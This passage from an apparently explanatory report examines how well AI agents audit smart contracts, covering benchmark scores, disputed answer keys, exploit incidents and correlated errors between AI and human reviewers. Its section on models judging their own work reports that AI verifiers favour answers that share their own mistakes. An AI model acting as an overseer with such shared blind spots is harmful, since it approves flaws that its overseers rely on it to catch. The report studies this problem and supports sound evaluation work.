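Tool makers may also have targeted the wrong flaws. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), an analysis of 23 audits by Trail of Bits, pointed out that earlier research had relied on researchers' ideas of what attackers might do rather than on counts of flaws in important contracts.

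Language models did not help much at first. Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) describes a four-month pilot in which auditors, developers and machine learning specialists tried to fit OpenAI's Codex model into the firm's audits. They had to work around the model's incorrect and inconsistent answers.

### EVMbench and its scores

By February 2026, AI models were good enough for OpenAI and Paradigm to release EVMbench, a benchmark with three tasks. The contract flaws it uses come from 40 past reviews, mostly Code4rena contests, with a few from audits of Tempo, a payments blockchain. Only high-severity flaws that lead to a loss of funds count, according to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026). In the detection task, an AI agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report, and another model judges which of the known flaws the report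 identifies. In the patching task, the agent has to remove a flaw without breaking the contract. In the exploit task, it has to steal funds on a private test blockchain.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best scores at EVMbench's launch were 45.6% for detection, by Claude Opus 4.6, and 41.5% for patching and 72% for exploits, both by GPT-5.3-Codex. These scores don't show that models were better at exploiting contracts than at reviewing them, because the tasks used different sets of flaws. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists 120 flaws for detection, 45 for patching and 24 for exploits. The form of the task probably matters too. OpenAI found that agents did best when they could keep trying until they had drained the funds, but sometimes stopped after the first flaw when asked to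 find flaws.

Sources give different sizes for the benchmark because its makers changed it. Early reports list 120 flaws and a top exploit score of 72.2%, while OpenAI's announcement now lists 117 flaws and a top score of 71.0%, with no explanation for the difference. Most later tests still use the original 120 flaws.

| Reviewer | Tested by | Month (2026) | Share of the 120 flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
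| Claude Opus 4.6 | EVMbench's makers | February | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Independent researchers | March | 47.5% |
| AuditAgent | Nethermind, which makes it | April | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Independent researchers | May | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Independent researchers | May | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with auditing instructions | Independent researchers | May | 80.8% |

Peng and colleagues reported the March result, and *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reported the three from May. In the last May result, the agent could consult 83 sets of written auditing instructions and choose freely among many of them as it worked. GPT-5.5 consulted some in all 40 projects and found 18 more flaws than it had without them.

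The instructions made little difference for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened them, yet it found 64 flaws when they were available and 62 when they weren't. A cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also opened none of them in two of its setups and found two or three fewer flaws. Differences of that size are probably due to chance, so a lead of a few flaws on EVMbench is weak evidence of a real difference.

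The same study also added up the prize money the contests had attached to the flaws each model found. GPT-5.5 without instructions found 66% of the flaws, but these were worth only 50% of the money. Opus 4.8 found 52% of the flaws, worth 26% of the money, and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 found 30%, worth just 3%. Code4rena paid much more for flaws that few entrants reported, so the models seem to have done best on flaws that many people had also noticed. The measure is erratic, though, because a few flaws account for much of the money. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share rose from 18% to 35% while it found only three more flaws.

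### The dispute over the answers

OpenZeppelin (2026) examined part of EVMbench within two weeks of its release and concluded that at least four of the flaws labelled high severity were not exploitable. All four came from the Tempo code. In one, the supposed theft required a subtraction to wrap around silently to a huge number, but contracts built with that compiler version stop with an error instead. Another supposedly let a user collect the same refund twice, but the contract rejects the second request.

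OpenAI and Paradigm do not appear to have replied publicly. The later reduction from 120 flaws to 117 could be a response, but it removes three flaws, not four.

An agent that rightly ignored all four would lose 3.3 percentage points. As OpenZeppelin says, that is enough to reorder a leaderboard. In the March test by Peng and colleagues, for example, 11 of the 26 combinations of model and software were within five flaws of one another. But 3.3 points is far too little to explain the rise from 46% to 81%.

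Yukseloglu (2026), announcing *EVMbench* for Paradigm, wrote that some of the benchmark's tasks came from unreleased contracts. These are the tasks a model is least likely to have read about in training, and OpenZeppelin's criticism puts some of their answers in doubt. OpenZeppelin was developing its own AI security tools when it published the criticism, but anyone can check its four examples against the code.

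### Eight old audits, reviewed again

EVMbench leaves out medium-severity flaws and takes its reference answers mostly from crowdsourced audit contests. Mansouri ran a smaller test that addresses both gaps. In it, Dedaub had AI agents audit the code from eight audits its own staff had completed, without hints or access to the original reports. The projects ranged from a few hundred to more than 12,000 lines of code, and each had originally taken two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days. The human auditors had reported 61 serious flaws.

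Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later. Six of the projects, with 22 of the serious flaws, were in Solidity, the most common smart contract language. On those, the typical agent found 23% of the flaws (about 5) in June and 45% (about 10) in the later run. The share reported by at least one agent rose less, from 59% (13) to 73% (16), so much of the improvement came from individual agents finding flaws that some agent could already find in June.

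Across all eight projects, severity made a large difference:

| Severity | In the human reports | Found by at least one agent | Found by agents but not by the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 16 |

The agents together found 77% of the critical and high flaws but only 38% of the medium ones. Mansouri says the medium flaws they missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's specification.

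Some of the gap may be due to the programming language. One audit, of a project in the less common language Move, contained 28 of the 61 flaws. The agents found only 9 of them, up from 3 in June, so the project accounts for 19 of the 29 flaws that no agent found. Mansouri's totals imply that the agents found 7 of the 11 flaws in the remaining project, which was written for the TON blockchain. Outside the Move project, they found 23 of 33, or 70%. If most of the Move flaws were of medium severity, the agents may have struggled partly with the language and not only with subtle flaws, but the published figures don't separate the two causes.

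Most of the improvement came from the models. Two plain models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, beat June's pipelines with a single short request each. Purpose-built systems still had an advantage. The best found 60% of the Solidity flaws, against 45% for a plain model. But Dedaub's highest-scoring system cost about $756 per 10,000 lines, compared with $13 to $22 for the single request. Dedaub had also rerun that system on only four of the six Solidity projects.

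The sample is so small that one flaw changes the overall percentages by more than 1.5 points and the Solidity percentages by 4.5. Dedaub ran each agent only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. An AI system matched the agents' findings to the human reports. The audits also date from before Dedaub's staff used AI, so the human side of the comparison is out of date.

Dedaub has an interest in the result, but it also published 16 serious flaws that its own auditors had missed, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

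### The same model with a better procedure

Xue and colleagues tuned their reviewer's procedure on ten projects and tested it on 13 others, which contained 114 serious flaws. Average recall on the 13 test projects rose from 28.6% to 70.3%, with the same model throughout.

The average hides a wide spread:

| Project | Serious flaws | Recall at the start | Recall after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gondi | 37 | 13% | 67% |
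| Ncoin | 21 | 41% | 86% |
| Frgmnt | 17 | 20% | 73% |
| Revert | 13 | 8% | 49% |
| Morpho | 7 | 0% | 38% |
| Eight smaller projects together | 19 | about 40% | about 81% |

Recall on the eight smaller projects ranged from 0% to 100%, but none had more than five serious flaws, and the project with 0% had only one. The results for Revert and Morpho are more informative. An earlier version of the procedure, tuned on a different set of projects, also had low recall on these two, at 42% and 31%, compared with 96% and 87% on two token projects. Recall on Revert and Morpho was probably low because they are hard for this kind of reviewer, not just by chance.

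A client who commissions one scan can't know in advance whether the project is more like Ncoin or more like Morpho. Although the 70% average fairly summarizes the reviewer's overall performance, it is a poor guide to what the reviewer missed in any one contract.

Three runs together found 78.9% of the flaws, while a single run found about 70%, so some misses were due to chance. The choice of model also mattered. The best competing tool averaged 44.3% with one model but 24.4% with the model that Xue and colleagues used. They ran the competing tools once each with default settings, and a team that knew those tools well might have done better.

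### Contracts that attackers had already robbed

A flaw found in an audit contest may be real but never be exploited. Two 2026 studies therefore tested AI reviewers on contracts that attackers had exploited.

Peng and colleagues collected 22 incidents from after mid-February 2026. By then, every model they tested had been released or was about to be, so the models can't have read about these thefts in training. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 13 of 22 (59%). Opus has two fewer cases because of technical failures, so the two models are practically tied.

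The incidents varied greatly in difficulty. In six incidents, at least seven of the eight agents spotted the flaw. Only one agent did in five others, and none did in four. EVMbench results were also a poor guide to results on the incidents. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools ranked second on EVMbench but last on the incidents, while GLM-5's score rose from 21% to 43%.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and reported much lower scores, although many of these thefts were old and well documented. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on detection. It scored 43.2% on cases the researchers classed as easy to exploit and 27.9% on the hard ones.

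The lower scores probably reflect a stricter task more than weaker models. The agent was given a contract's address and had to fetch the code itself, which was readable source code in about four cases out of five. It then had to name the faulty function and choose the type of flaw from five categories, whereas an agent in the other study could list any number of suspected flaws. GPT-5.5 named the right function in 51% of cases and the right type in 56%. Answering "accounting error" every time would have given the right type in 32%.

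Huang and colleagues also asked agents to repair 94 of the contracts, and the results are a reason for caution about letting an AI reviewer fix what it finds. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the original attack in 48% of cases, but they also let ordinary transactions through in only 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 99% of cases but preserved ordinary use in only 1%, so nearly all of them made the contract unusable.

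AI reviewers can also find flaws that nobody knew about. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how zkSecurity's AI auditor found a critical flaw in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The flaw would have let a dishonest user forge one of the mathematical checks in a supporting library. People confirmed the flaw and worked out its impact, and the developers fixed it. OpenVM is cryptographic software, not a smart contract, and one success doesn't show how often such searches fail. But nobody had reported this flaw before, so the AI can't have been repeating an earlier finding.

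### The flaws that remain hard

AI reviewers reliably find familiar flaws that are visible in one place. In the March test, all 26 setups found a flaw in one project, and nearly all found flaws in two others. The flaws involved missing permission checks and simple forms of reentrancy. Most of the thefts that almost every agent could explain involved a clear error within a single function.

The hardest projects involved subtle rounding errors, records that became inconsistent over several steps, and rules particular to one protocol. None of the 26 setups found the flaw in Abracadabra, a contest project, in which a calculation rounded in the wrong direction, much like Balancer's. Only one found a flaw in Coinbase's wallet that could give a valid instruction from one blockchain a different effect when someone repeated it on another.

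An AI reviewer can also call flawed code secure. In a project called Sequence, no setup found either of the two listed flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the mechanism that contained one of them as secure. A client who read that report would have had less reason to check that mechanism than a client with no report.

These limits resemble the ones that Zhang, Zhang and their co-authors described for rule-based tools, which also have most trouble with flaws that depend on what a particular protocol is supposed to do. Language models, however, can often infer this from the code and documentation, and each generation does so more often. The examples above are from models of early 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra might well find some of these flaws. But the general pattern lasted from March to the autumn, when Dedaub's agents were still missing flaws in business logic and accounting.

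### The answer key is what people found

Except in the tests on thefts, these scores count only flaws that earlier reviewers had found. OpenAI acknowledges that EVMbench cannot reliably determine whether anything else an agent reports is a real flaw.

Dedaub's experiment shows how much this can matter, because its staff checked the agents' extra findings. On the original list of 61 flaws, the auditors score 100% by definition and the agents score 52%. Adding the 16 that only the agents found makes a list of 77:

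| | Original list (61 flaws) | Enlarged list (77 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Dedaub's auditors | 100% | 79% |
| All agents together | 52% | 62% |

The auditors' lead shrinks from 48 percentage points to 17. The new figures still don't measure either side's true recall, because neither list includes flaws that both sides missed. The comparison is also between a collection of agents and one audit team per project. The staff examined only each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, so the agents may have found more.

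Xue and colleagues' reviewer averaged 70% on benchmark projects but found only 47% of the serious flaws in the live contest with 896 submitters. The gap may partly reflect a longer list of known flaws, since a large crowd can find more than a small team, so the reviews could be equally good despite the different scores. The contest code may also have been harder to review.

### Models may have read the answers

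Code4rena's public reports go back to 2021. Zhang and colleagues downloaded them to build their collection of findings, and any developer of a language model could have done the same. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 projects date from before August 2025, so the models may have seen the reports during training. EVMbench cuts off internet access during the test, which stops an agent from looking up the answers but not from using what it has already learned. The benchmark also contains a marker that developers can use to exclude it from future training data, but the marker doesn't cover the original reports.

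Neither OpenZeppelin nor Peng and colleagues showed that a model had memorised an answer, and the results are mixed. Sequence, the only project in which all 26 setups missed every flaw, was from October 2025, after the training data of several models ended. This is consistent with memorisation helping. But the next three hardest projects were from 2024, and on average only 4% of attempts found their flaws, although the reports had been public for well over a year. Training on a report therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise the flaw.

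The best models also did better on the new incidents than on EVMbench, which suggests that their ability is mostly real. This comparison is also imperfect, because each incident had one flaw serious enough for a thief to exploit, while the contest projects often had several.

Xue and colleagues reduced the risk that models had been trained on the test material by using 2026 contests and unpublished internal audits. Mansouri's audits were older, and if Dedaub had published the reports, some models may have been trained on them. This also affects the comparison between June and the later run, because newer models usually have newer training data. Such exposure is less likely to explain a doubling in four months, since old reports would have been available to both generations of models.

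### False alarms

A reviewer can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) reports that an older tool, MANDO-GURU, found every test contract that had an access control or reentrancy flaw, but only 22% of its warnings were right, because it flagged most contracts. The study's own AI system, EvoVuln, found 81% of the vulnerable contracts, and 66% of its warnings were right.

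Even that 66% may not carry over to ordinary code, because the share of correct warnings depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a tool catches 81% of flawed contracts and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones:

| Flawed contracts in every 100 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.5 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 16.2 | 16 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 19 | 18% |

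The tool is equally good in each row. A team with careful developers and several earlier audits is closest to the bottom row, so it will spend most of its checking time on false alarms.

EVMbench does not penalise false alarms, so Peng and colleagues warn that its scores probably overstate how useful the agents are. In the May tests, between 12% and 33% of the leading models' reports matched a flaw on the list. The list contains only high-severity flaws, so some of the other reports must have described real but less severe problems, and some may have been new discoveries. There were also few enough reports for a person to check. GPT-5.5 with instructions made 293 reports on 40 projects, or about seven per project, of which five matched nothing on the list.

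Mansouri's figures are more encouraging. Of the ten most severe findings that an agent reported on each project, 4.5 on average were already in the human report and 1.1 were serious flaws that the auditors had missed. The agents themselves rated the rest as minor, and staff manually reviewed only findings that they had rated medium or above. The high acceptance rate of Xue and colleagues' reports in the live contest also suggests that a good filter can remove most false alarms, though it may remove some real flaws too.

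### People and AI together

None of these studies measured how much a person and an AI reviewer find together, compared with either alone in the same amount of time. That number would be the most useful, since most auditors now work with AI. Mansouri says that AI has improved the efficiency and coverage of Dedaub's auditors, but gives no figures, and points out that the experiment can't show what a person and AI achieve together.

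Peng and colleagues argue that agents should scan for common flaws while people contribute knowledge of the protocol. They cite EVMbench's own tests, in which GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with a hint about the faulty mechanism, and to 95.8% with more specific hints. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the hints came from the answer key, and an auditor who could give the same hint would already have found the flaw. The tests show that models can exploit more flaws when given correct hints, but not that auditors can provide such hints for the flaws models miss.

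Firms are trying AI review both before and after manual review. Nethermind has run its AI tool after its auditors finished their manual reviews, so the tool could catch what they overlooked without influencing what they looked for. At Trail of Bits, AI agents worked first. Dahlgren reports that the analysis tools the agents built exposed an unchecked input that could have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The order may matter a good deal, because an auditor who starts with an AI report can go straight to the harder questions but may also trust the parts that the AI has marked as secure.

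## Whether different reviewers miss the same flaws

Suppose two reviewers each find half of the flaws in a contract. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the flaws, so together they will find about 75%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they will still find only 50%, and the client will have paid for a second review that found nothing new. Each reviewer finds 50% in both cases, so their individual scores don't show how much the second review adds.

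Reviewers who trained differently and never talk to each other can still miss the same flaws if some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose a contract has 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer finds half of the flaws on average, but the second mostly finds the same easy ones as the first.

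| Reviewers | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% | 50% |

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether people's errors are independent involved programmers rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers who calculated the benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently.

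Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

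The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact mathematics but not always in limited-precision arithmetic. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered the case where the angle is zero but forgot the case of 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing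 may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, the flaws left in a contract after several audits will tend to be the kind that different reviewers all miss.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students disputed the result. They called the student programmers' process casual and the acceptance tests too small, and said they had found very few identical faults in their own experiment, which followed stricter rules. Nearly five years after their first report, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures, and had published no test of independence. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one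 of the critics. The group tested programs from a process much like UCLA's and also rejected independence.

Extra versions were still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, at least two out of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, while a single program failed on roughly 17 times as many. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about one in a million.

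*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst groups of three failed 419 times, so voting removed one program's unusual failures but not the shared ones.

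All of these failures came from mistakes in writing code, and noticing someone else's mistake is a different task. But Knight and Leveson's reply also describes a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused simultaneous failures. They suspect that people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

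Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions, where shared mistakes are easy to identify. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

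Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Two models sold by different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, so buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee reviewers that make different errors.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure, error consistency, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

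(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each answer. It also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

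That trend may not hold for code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. Weak models may all make the same elementary mistakes when they write code. On multiple-choice questions, strong models may mostly fail where one wrong option is especially tempting or the answer key is wrong, and either would make their errors look alike. The models in all three studies are also well behind the best of late 2026, so we don't yet know whether stronger models are more likely to miss the same flaws when they review code.

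Some pairs of models differ much more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to predict which, and compares four pairs on difficult science questions. Among the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%. A model's technical design is a poor guide to such differences. In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), GPT-4 and the far smaller Gemma-3 both caught many flaws and raised many false alarms, while two models that shared a different design behaved quite differently from each other.

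The best evidence on finding bugs in real code comes from Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*. They took old snapshots of 20 software projects, collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and had ten models search the snapshots. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times and checked which of the bugs other models found. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that Luna never found, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found in all nine runs. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, that chance would have been between 12% and 17%, regardless of how often Luna found the bug.

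### Models as judges of their own work

A model that checks code or answers without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment. If that judgment is wrong in the same way as the writer's, the model will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

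Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

Models that verify solutions show the same weakness. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that they were biased towards accepting wrong solutions that came from themselves or from models in their own family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from using a verifier from another family.

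*CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality, since a model may prefer an answer from its own family because that answer is better. The evidence is stronger for shared mistakes than for favouritism. If shared mistakes are the main cause of leniency, hiding who wrote the code will not make a similar reviewer stricter.

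Agreement among many AI reviewers can also mislead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, with several agents required to agree before a change is approved. It concedes that a model may overlook the flaws it tends to write, and recommends specialised security models for the final check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some told to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library contained a particular flaw, but one practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

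A majority vote is a poor way to combine reviewers when the aim is to miss as few flaws as possible, because it discards real flaws that only one reviewer noticed. Combined recall counts those flaws, but someone then has to check every flaw reported by only one reviewer.

### Estimating the flaws that everyone missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a later catch. The method was first applied to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Teams wanted to use it to help decide whether a document needed another inspection.

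With two reviewers, the standard formula is

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of the flaws A found, so B presumably found half of all the flaws, which puts the total at 30. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain undiscovered.

This reasoning holds only if B is as likely to find a flaw that A missed as one that A found. In the earlier example with 20 easy and 20 hard flaws, each reviewer finds about 20, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25 flaws in total. The reviewers have found 24 different flaws between them, so only one appears to be left when there are actually 16. Shared misses make the estimate too low because the large overlap looks like evidence of a thorough search. If reviewers divide up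 the code, their small overlap makes the estimate too high.

Inspection researchers know about this problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) proposes a version that doesn't assume independence. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (Walia, Carver and Nagappan, 2008) tested newer formulas from biology on data from 73 inspectors and found some that suited inspections better. But more inspectors and better formulas can't reveal a flaw that none of the inspectors could have recognised, because such a flaw doesn't affect how much their findings overlap.

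The two-reviewer formula is especially risky to use on repeated runs of one AI model. In the study by Paina and colleagues, about 57% of the bugs reported in one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another. The formula would therefore imply that each run had found more than half of all the bugs, but a run found less than 8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed.

### Mixing models

Dedaub's agents together found 73% of the serious flaws in its Solidity projects. If agents missed flaws independently, two with the typical recall of 45% would together find about 70%, and three would find 83%. Dedaub tried many more than three setups, so they must have missed many of the same flaws. It's unclear from this test whether combining agents helped because the models differed or because there were more attempts, since each agent ran only once.

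*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) has the same problem on a smaller scale. Reviewers from two model families each reported defects that the other missed, but a single model can also report different defects from one run to the next. The study had no repeat runs for comparison, and the paper warns against attributing the difference to model family.

Paina and colleagues report that one run of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs and five runs together found 26.7%. Five independent reviewers, each with the recall of a single run, would have found about 58%.

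Using different models probably helps a review more than rerunning the same one, although the clearest comparison comes from writing code rather than reviewing it. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote, groups with more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of code review, reports less encouraging results. Adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct, because the second model added more false alarms than new bugs. But F1 may be a poor guide for a contract that holds millions of dollars, where a missed flaw may cost far more than an hour spent checking a false alarm. The study also found that in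 19 of 150 code samples, none of the five models found anything.

Improving one reviewer may be a better first step than adding others. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a benchmark of code changes with known bugs. Instructions encouraging an agent to explore more improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Setups with several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

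A second model is usually worth adding when missed flaws are expensive, and one from a different family is more likely to help. To measure how much it adds, a client has to compare its findings with those from another run of the first model, on the kind of code that needs review.

### Mixing people and models

In the same benchmark, the bugs that AI reviewers miss overlap with those that people miss. Half of its 1,000 open-source tasks involve a bug that human reviewers caught before the change was merged, and half involve a bug that surfaced only later. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of the ones they had missed.

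The overlap in missed bugs was modest. People found 50% of the bugs and the agent found 71.9%. Together they found 82.1%, compared with the 86% they would have found if their misses had been independent. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so the 50% doesn't measure human skill. Like other lists of known flaws, the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

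People and models were also good at different things. Yang and colleagues found that people were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. In Paina and colleagues' study, wrong calculations or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Some of that difference may arise because maintainers often learn of a bug when the software fails in use, while the agents mostly read code. Auditors also mostly read code, so their findings may resemble the agents' more than the maintainers' fixes do.

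Dedaub's comparison on smart contracts also found that its agents and its auditors each caught serious flaws that the others missed. Most of the flaws missed on both sides were of medium severity, so people and models may have trouble with the same general kind of flaw even when they miss different examples of it.

These combined figures all come from adding two separate lists together, which assumes that a person would read every AI report and recognise which ones were right. People don't always do so. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to the places the AI had flagged. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of severe ones or save any time. There is good evidence that people and models miss different flaws, but much less that a person working with a model will catch all the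 flaws that either would find alone.

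## How far the audit record carries over to AI-written code

Most AI-written code will never get an audit. A developer or another model will read it, perhaps briefly, and merge it into a larger program. The argument that such reviews will do worse than audits has four steps:

1. An audit gives a small program unusually expert and well-paid attention.
2. Serious flaws still get through.
3. Ordinary review of AI-written code gives each line less attention.
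4. Ordinary review should therefore miss a larger share of the serious flaws.

The conclusion is only about the share missed. The number of flaws that end up in use also depends on how much code there is and how often its authors make mistakes:

flaws left = lines of code × flaws per line × share missed

The harm those flaws do depends on what the code controls and how soon someone repairs it. Some objections to the argument are about these two factors, so the objections and the conclusion can both be right.

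### How much attention an audit buys

The eight audits that Dedaub repeated with AI agents give a rough idea of how fast experts work. They took two to four auditors 4 to 30 working days each and covered a few hundred to more than 12,000 lines. Mansouri doesn't say which team or duration went with which project, so the pairings below are assumptions. They match small projects with short audits and large projects with long ones, using 300 lines for "a few hundred".

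| Assumed audit | Auditor-days | Lines per auditor-day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lines, 2 auditors for 4 days each | 8 | 38 |
| 12,000 lines, 4 auditors for 30 days each | 120 | 100 |
| 12,000 lines, 30 days of work in total | 30 | 400 |

The last row allows for the possibility that the published days were total effort and not the length of the audit.

Suppose one developer directs coding agents that write 1,000 lines a day. Keeping up would take ten full-time auditors if each reviewed 100 lines a day, and two or three even if each reviewed 400. Dedaub's staff did these audits before they used AI, so auditors may now work faster, but few teams could afford close to this many auditors per developer.

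The number of changes can be a problem for reviewers, as can their size. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* mentions a developer, working partly with Claude, whose public profile showed more than 1,000 commits (saved changes) in a week. A colleague who spent 40 hours reviewing them would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. Commits are often tiny, and teams usually review several together, so counting each one separately is an extreme way to measure the workload.

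Attention per line can also be misleading. Nearly every line of a lending contract can affect someone's money, while much of an ordinary application can't do serious harm. If 2,000 lines of a 100,000-line application handle logins and payments, a team could spend 20 auditor-days on those lines and skim the rest. That is probably the best use of scarce experts, but it depends on choosing the right 2,000 lines. Ekubo apparently thought its routers were too low-risk to audit, and Balancer's developers expected their rounding to have little effect.

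### How much people take part

AI companies' own code is a useful test of the third step because models already write most of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found that AI was automating parts of the company's research, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, explains how the company arrived at that figure. By September, AI was completing 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, according to Huxiu, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote core parts.

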